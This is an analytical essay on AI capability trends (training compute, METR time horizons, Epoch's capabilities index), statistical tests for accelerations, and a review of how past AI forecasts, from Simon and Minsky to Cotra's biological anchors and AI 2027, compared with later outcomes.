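In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute for the largest projects had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew about 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings in 61 months, between AlexNet, the program behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in 2017. OpenAI later added older systems and divided the history into two eras. In the first, compute doubled about every two years.

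The 3.4-month trend was already ending when OpenAI described it. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took roughly twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier, while the trend implied more than 500 times as much. Ending the series with GPT-3 instead of AlphaGo Zero would have given a doubling time of nearly five months.

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues drew the eras differently in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), using 123 notable systems. In their account, compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They dated a third era to late 2015, when companies began to build a separate group of large-scale models. These models used 10 to 100 times more compute than the others, but their compute doubled only about every ten months. Robi Rahman and David Owen of Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, reported in 2024 that the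 compute of notable models had been doubling roughly every six months since 2010.

| Analysis | Models included | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest training runs | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable systems | Before 2010 | About 20 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable systems | 2010–2022 | About 6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models only | 2015–2022 | About 10 months |
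| Rahman and Owen | Notable models | From 2010 | About 6 months |

Each rate may fairly describe the models and years it covers, but they lead to very different forecasts. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold with a 3.4-month doubling time and 64-fold with a ten-month one.

When a series is short, a single model can change the estimated growth rate a lot. The data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include estimates of training compute for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and for two leading models of summer 2025. xAI's Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, which implies a doubling time of six months. OpenAI's GPT-5, released four weeks after Grok 4, used only about three times as much as GPT-4, which implies 17 months. Both doubling times rest on rough guesses, because companies rarely disclose these figures and Epoch's range for GPT-5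 spans a factor of ten.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of AI capability over time. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizons of leading models released since 2019 had doubled about every seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that growth was "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both sets and three starting dates:

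| Models released since | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the first figure in the last column partly reuses old estimates. The other figures changed because the new tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. The horizon of the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214.

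These choices greatly affect forecasts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged set. Extending that to the end of 2026 with the three doubling times in the last column gives horizons of about 22, 45 and 124 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts how Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median forecast to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. In February, METR estimated the next Claude Opus's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

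*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, gives the latest estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, almost the same as the original tasks gave for models released since 2024, and slower than the 89 days from the enlarged set. The drop from the earlier figure of seven months therefore doesn't show that progress sped up sharply during 2026. Most of it comes from leaving out the slower years before 2024.

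The new doubling time of 3.6 months counts against one forecast of a slowdown. It equals tenfold growth a year, the rate in the title of *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026. The post forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

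### Telling four months from seven

According to the same post, an early estimate that horizons were doubling every three to five months rested on only six data points. A simple calculation shows how little six models can reveal. Suppose they appear at two-month intervals over ten months, and each model's horizon typically lies about half a doubling above or below the trend. If we measure progress in doublings, a seven-month doubling time is a slope of 1/7, or 0.14 doublings a month, and a four-month doubling time is a slope of 0.25. The standard error of a fitted slope is

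scatter / √(sum of squared distances of the dates from their average).

The dates are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months, with an average of 5. Their squared distances from the average are 25, 9, 1, 1, 9 and 25, which add up to 70. The standard error is therefore 0.5/√70, or about 0.06 doublings a month. The two slopes differ by 0.107, or only 1.8 standard errors.

The usual threshold for ruling out chance is 1.96 standard errors. A forecaster who measured a doubling time of exactly four months would have a 95% interval from 2.7 to 7.5 months, which would not rule out the old trend. If the forecaster also had to estimate the scatter from the same six models, the interval would widen to between 2.4 and 12 months.

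The same arithmetic applies to claims of a slowdown. If horizons had been doubling every four months and six new models fit a doubling time of seven months, that would not show that progress had slowed. A single disappointing release, such as GPT-5, which was followed by talk of an AI winter, is even weaker evidence.

Waiting for more models makes the two slopes easier to tell apart. If new models keep coming out every two months, a record of 12 models covers 22 months and the standard error falls to 0.021, so the two slopes differ by five standard errors. Doubling the number of models cuts the error by almost two-thirds because the models also span a longer period.

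### Testing for a break

To test for a break, a statistician first fits one straight line to the data and then fits two lines that meet at a chosen date:

level = a + b·t + c·(time since the break, or zero before it).

Here *b* is the old slope and *c* is the change in slope. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting *c* to zero gives the straight line. So statisticians score each line by how badly it fits, plus a penalty for each parameter. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) adds 2 points per parameter, and the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) adds the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 2.8 points for 17 observations. A lower total is better for both.

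Someone who tries every possible date for a bend and keeps the best one has many chances to find a bend by luck, so they need stronger evidence. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how much stronger. For one changed coefficient and a date fixed in advance, the test statistic for the improvement in fit must exceed about 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level. If the statistician searches the middle 70% of the series for the date, it must exceed about 8.7.

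Epoch ran such a test on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

The bent line had a lower AIC than the straight line (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4), so both measures favour a break. Epoch counted two extra parameters for the bent line, the date of the break and the new slope, which add a penalty of 4 to its AIC. Adding that penalty back to the AIC difference of 5.2 gives an improvement in fit of 9.2, far above 3.8 but only just above Andrews's figure of 8.7. The comparison with Andrews's figure is rough, because it assumes a long series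 and a somewhat different kind of break. Epoch calculated from the AIC that the data favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1. A standard correction for small samples would reduce that to about 4 to 1, so in December 2025 the break was likely but not certain.

The date of the acceleration was much less clear. When Epoch repeated the test on random resamples of its data, the 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Many people attribute the acceleration to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, after the interval for the date had ended. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, raises the same puzzle about time horizons, because the faster trend there seemed to start in February or March 2024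 and included several models without step-by-step reasoning. Epoch's fit to METR's data put the break in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%. The best-fitting date of a break is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

### What another year of data showed

Epoch AI's first test compared a bent line only with a straight one, though a smooth curve might have fitted better than either. Its later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight shapes on four measures of capability. In a series of backtests, Epoch fitted each shape to the early data, forecast the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process.

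Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capabilities index, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. But several smooth curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

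The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. The result may be because companies had not trained their models for such conditions, or because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warned that other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

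With data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its index had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. The estimates are based on 13 and 10 record-setting models, respectively. By then the evidence for faster growth was much stronger than in early 2025, when data from six models were hardly enough to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of seven.

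The new question is whether growth has sped up again. Todd considered this earlier in 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and noted that one sign of it, a jump in performance on long tasks, was a single data point. An unusually large increase in training compute might have caused the jump.

Whether a trend seems to have accelerated can depend heavily on the date at which we divide it. Across the 13 record-setting reasoning models, the index rose at 14.8 points a year from the first model to GPT-5, in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to the last, in June 2026. If we instead divide the series at the next record-setter, GPT-5 Pro, which was released two months later with almost the same score, the rates are 12.8 and 18.2, an acceleration of 42%. Neither division is better than the other, and the whole difference comes from two months in which the record hardly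 moved.

There is a stronger claim of a recent break at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a broader METR estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

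The published points also allow for a smaller change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted the chart with different sets of models and found that a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, matched it quite well. This is a brief forum comment, but the distinction matters for forecasting because a jump raises every later forecast by the same amount, whereas a steeper slope raises them by a growing amount.

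A new regime on a benchmark may also look different at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. OpenAI's observed horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. The gap between extrapolated and observed horizons is large enough to matter to anyone who treats a benchmark horizon as the length of a real project. The slower growth is less convincing because four months at one company is too short to establish a new regime, slow or fast.

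### Curves that keep getting steeper

A forecaster can also expect growth to keep accelerating without another break. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Its timeline model relied partly on METR's horizons, which the group has called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

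A physicist who writes under the name titotal attacked this assumption in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Like Roodman's equation for world output, such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take another 40.5, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. As titotal pointed out, the starting horizon then hardly affects the forecast. Suppose the goal is a horizon of 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work:

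| Starting horizon | Each doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64 months | 35 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |

Starting with a system 3,600 times less capable delays the goal by only seven months on the accelerating curve. This result comes almost entirely from the assumed 10%, but titotal argued that the team had done little to justify that figure and that the curve fitted METR's earlier data badly. Many other curves would fit the few available points at least as well.

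Eli Lifland, replying for the team, accepted several corrections and revised the model but defended its general shape. He argued that an AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point for such an AI to exist. Moving from one-month to two-month tasks may also require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. Cotra similarly argues that people can usually divide long projects into shorter tasks, so a system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might be able to complete much larger ones.

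These are good reasons to expect an eventual speed-up, but they don't establish that it has started or that 10% is the right figure. Later data have not settled the matter. In the 20 months between METR's first report and its November 2026 update, the horizon would double 5.6 times on the accelerating curve in the table, and the same number of times if it doubled steadily every 3.6 months. Halfway through that period, the two curves are only 0.4 doublings apart, less than the scatter of individual models in the earlier example. By November 2027, however, the accelerating curve would be about seven times as high as the steady one, so two forecasters could agree on every measurement up to November 2026 and still make very different forecasts for 2027.

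Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, and their horizons have grown faster since then, even though further gains are harder. The underlying acceleration may therefore be larger than METR's chart suggests.

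### Fifty-two measurements from one programme

Almost all of these arguments depend on METR or Epoch. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how far the public record supports such forecasts, using 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies had not disclosed enough to estimate the compute of most closed models, and METR's data covered none of the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Forecasters who want to predict capability from compute can therefore use only seven of these systems, which are not a random sample of the 62.

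Costa also counted 71 quantitative findings, mainly benchmark results, of which 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. The findings came from 16 sources, but by a standard measure they were as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 equally represented sources. One researcher selected the sample, so the exact percentages would probably differ in another.

Many measurements from one source are worth less than the same number from separate sources because they share errors. METR tests its models on largely the same tasks, compares them with the same estimates of human time and fits the same kind of curve. If the errors of any two measurements have a correlation of ρ, then *n* measurements are only as useful for estimating an average as

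n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, METR's 52 results would be worth about 8.5 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 only about two. Even an unlimited number of further results from the same programme could never be worth more than 1/ρ.

The effect of a shared error on a forecast depends on the error's form. If METR overestimated every human time by half, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the trend to account for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

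An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. METR had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 longest tasks, and estimated the rest. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, horizons on the enlarged set doubled 6.5 times in 986 days, or once every 151 days. If the times for the longest tasks were double their true values, and the latest horizon was therefore doubled too, horizons would really have doubled 5.5 times, or once every 179 days. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks.

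Revising the tasks can change the slope too. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the original and enlarged task sets and found that one doubling on the original set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the enlarged one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A chart that used the original set for early models and the enlarged set for recent ones could therefore show an acceleration caused by the change of tasks.

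Data from a separate measurement programme helps more than another dozen data points from the same one. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated time horizons on the WeirdML benchmark and found that they doubled every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). These horizons are much longer than METR's, at about 38 hours compared with 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the doubling time is close to the 131 days, or 4.3 months, that METR found for models since 2023. This agreement is good evidence of rapid growth since 2023, but not of a break in 2024.

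Even perfectly independent measurements would not be enough to forecast how long the present pace will last. The 13 record-setting reasoning models all belong to one regime, so they help to estimate its slope but count as a single episode for estimating how long such regimes last. That episode has not ended, and the slower one that preceded it started before Epoch's data begin, so the index does not yet contain one complete regime.

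## How past forecasts of AI have fared

People have been publishing forecasts of AI for about seventy years, and we can now check some of them against what happened. The best-known early forecasts overestimated progress, while most of those made since about 2020 have underestimated it. A forecast may fail because of a wrong number in a sound calculation (a *parameter* error), a false or missing assumption (a *structural* error), or a change in the underlying process after the forecast was made (an unforeseen change of regime).

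### The early optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978, and by 1970 he was making a similar forecast for 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

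Muehlhauser (2016) read many such forecasts in their original context and found that people often exaggerate them. Simon's next sentences discuss which jobs people would still do best, including rough manual work and face-to-face services, so he was not predicting that machines would take over everything. Even so, his claim about what machines would be able to do was wrong by decades. Another famous forecast may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was carelessly written, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

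AI researchers as a group were less optimistic than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years, which could still prove correct.

Most later claims about the record of AI forecasts go back to a single collection of forecasts taken from published statements. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, assembled the collection, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed it in 2012. They found that more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. This looks like strong evidence that forecasters always expect AI in about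 twenty years.

The sample is unrepresentative, though. Muehlhauser sorted its 65 forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who knew each other from 1990s mailing lists, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011–12. Most of the interviews appeared on a website MIRI had created. He thought searchers from a different social network might have found quite different forecasts. The contractors could also collect only written forecasts, and most early AI papers contain none. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date.

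The collection contains only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, so it offers almost no evidence about the expert-systems boom. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about profitable specialised programs rather than human-level AI. The familiar story that researchers repeatedly promised human-level AI and failed to deliver it therefore depends mostly on what a few colleagues said between roughly 1956 and 1973.

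These forecasters were wrong mainly in their assumptions about how AI would work. Some believed that whatever made a program good at chess would also make it good at everything else, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do little except play chess. Better estimates of computer speed would not have corrected this mistake.

### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Professional forecasters predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

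| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%. Forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt thought even that was surprisingly bold. He also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The best score in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

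A single result, from a Google model called Minerva, accounts for the miss on MATH. It came out on the day the forecasts were due for scoring, so the forecasters would have looked much more accurate if the deadline had been a day earlier. Minerva combined extra training on mathematical text with prompts that made the model work step by step, and hardly anyone had tried this on MATH before. The miss therefore seems due more to an unforeseen change of method than to a misjudged growth rate. But it would still have been sensible to forecast a wider range of outcomes. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on another benchmark, Lambada, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's introduction.

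Some forecasters learned from the surprise. *AI forecasting two years in* scores the predictions that Steinhardt registered in July 2022 for the following June. The MATH result was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was slightly above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. So even in 2022 not all AI forecasters were cautious, although two questions are too few to show that anyone had a reliable method.

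### Tournaments and surveys

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast long-term risks. Some were experts in the subjects and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

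Superforecasters and experts were both too cautious about AI, superforecasters more so. In the first round, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, and it had passed that level by mid-2023. They put the chance of AI reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, while experts put it at 8.6%. Superforecasters may have learned from forecasting elections and wars to expect slow change, which is usually a good assumption.

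Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, notes that they were only fourteen months apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that interval.

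A shift in a survey median doesn't always mean that people have changed their minds. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six leading conferences and journals, while the 2022 survey had about 700 from two. The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Respondents give probabilities for a few dates, and the analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Sarma and colleagues say that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Rewording probably didn't cause the 13-year shift between the two surveys, though, because their questions were mostly identical.

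Neither median date has arrived, so we can't score those forecasts yet. We can score one question from December 2024, when more than 1,000 researchers estimated how long AI would need to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about thirty years, or around 2054. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

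Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports this result and scores many other forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's figures it passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic growth by now.

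Todd attributes his errors partly to being slow to accept that AI progress had sped up. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable at the time, but the new trend continued. He also wrongly assumed that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

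Cotra, whose forecasts of time horizons also proved too low, predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later thought this forecast had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous when she looked closely (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s was a model that Cotra built for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She asked how much computing it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and how soon anyone could afford that much. To estimate the computing required, she took a weighted average of estimates based on several *biological anchors*, such as the computing power of a human brain and the total computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. To estimate when it would be affordable, she estimated the growth of *effective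 compute*, which is the amount of computing available multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. Her median date for when someone could afford to train such an AI was in the early 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem, draws on a report card by John Crox that compared the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors model with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra was fairly close on spending and chip prices, but she expected better algorithms to make computing 30% more productive each year, and the later estimate was 200%. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

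A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. If human-level AI needs *k* times as much effective compute as was available in 2020, and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait is

years = log k / log g.

Astral Codex Ten puts the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude, so *k* is a trillion:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
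| Cotra's growth rate | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.6× | 18 | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than the first row mainly because she expected growth to slow. Correcting only the figure for algorithms removes nine of the ten years between the first row and the last. The strange-looking anchors mattered little by comparison, since an anchor ten times too high would delay the date by less than two years at Cotra's growth rate and by only one year at the corrected rate.

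Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one paper with six data points. It measured how much less computation later programs needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet, and found that the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra thought progress on a harder goal might be slower, so she roughly doubled the halving time. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains. Even the paper's own rate, about 68% a year, would have been far too low. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

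Cotra's main error was in a parameter, but she also made a structural one by entering several growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Letting algorithmic progress range from 30% to 200% would have produced a much wider spread of dates.

A reader of the post-mortem suspected instead that social pressure had largely fixed Cotra's answer in advance. If one input had pointed to 2030, the reader thought, she might have adjusted others until the date looked respectable. The reader's evidence was that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of which was faster algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten replied that she had used the only suitable study and that most of her other inputs were right. The suspicion is hard to test because an honest forecaster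 would also have changed several inputs over two years.

When Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as encouraging because it agrees with other current forecasts, though that agreement doesn't show the date is accurate. The model now uses measured growth rates, but it still relies on a guess about how much computing human-level AI requires.

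### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The scenario *AI 2027* has been scored unusually thoroughly, partly because its authors did it themselves. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice.

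The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the 15 numerical predictions. Seven concerned computing power, which had grown nearly as expected, so they averaged by category to stop these from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. By July 2026, newer data had raised the category-based figure to about 75%. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It put the largest AI company's yearly revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion.

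Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has since moved his forecasts in both directions. Some are for an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The later ones are for a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than compete using the world's best human researchers and no AI.

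| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding automation, then superintelligence | 2027, in the scenario |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The April change is from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had changed little but that they trusted their method more. They no longer relied only on METR's time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, and they had added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

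Less than three months later they changed their dates sharply, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR investigated for eleven weeks and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the company's extra speed. Since Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, this implies that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this puts the real world five months ahead of the original scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

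It is too early to classify this error. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the parameters and the structure of their model and reached no firm conclusion. The measurement could also be wrong. METR called the 80% a guess, and when it varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At the low end of that range, there would have been little speed-up for the August model to explain.

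Another weakness is that one of their new estimates relies on a small and unusual minority of the simulated futures from their existing model. They kept only those that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which was very unlikely under the model, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several of these also assume that the latest trend will continue.

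### Always too optimistic, or always too cautious

AI forecasting has had one era of excessive optimism, that of Simon and Minsky, and one of excessive caution, that of Minerva and the Millennium problems. People who generalise from one of these eras often conclude that forecasters are always too optimistic or always too cautious. Within an era, forecasters read the same papers and react to the same surprises, so their errors tend to go in the same direction, and a hundred missed forecasts may amount to one episode. If we count eras instead of forecasts, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the next era will be one of excessive caution, the same as if we had observed no eras.

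Lessons from the field's early failures may have contributed to the excessive caution of later forecasts. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from those failures. Anyone who now moves every forecast closer to correct for the caution of 2021–26 could predict advances too early if progress slows.

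Even within a single era, the choice of forecasts can also lead to either conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the public predictions it calls the "loudest". By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd found nearly the opposite pattern because he mostly examined numerical forecasts by panels and researchers. Famous people's predictions attract attention when they are bold, so a list of the loudest will contain many that were too early.

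The two lists also differ in what they measure. In the ledger, a prediction fails if the event misses its deadline, even by a few months. Todd judges that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that many of the things they expected within six months took six to eighteen. By comparison, the researchers who expected a Millennium problem to take until 2054 were off by 28 years.

The accuracy of a forecast also depends on what is being predicted. In the 2021 contest, AI progressed faster than forecast in mathematics and slower than forecast in recognizing deliberately altered images. Hinton's forecast could come true only if hospitals changed how they worked, whereas the Olympiad forecast required only a high score. The fact that benchmark forecasts have been too low since 2021 is therefore little reason to apply the same correction to forecasts about jobs.

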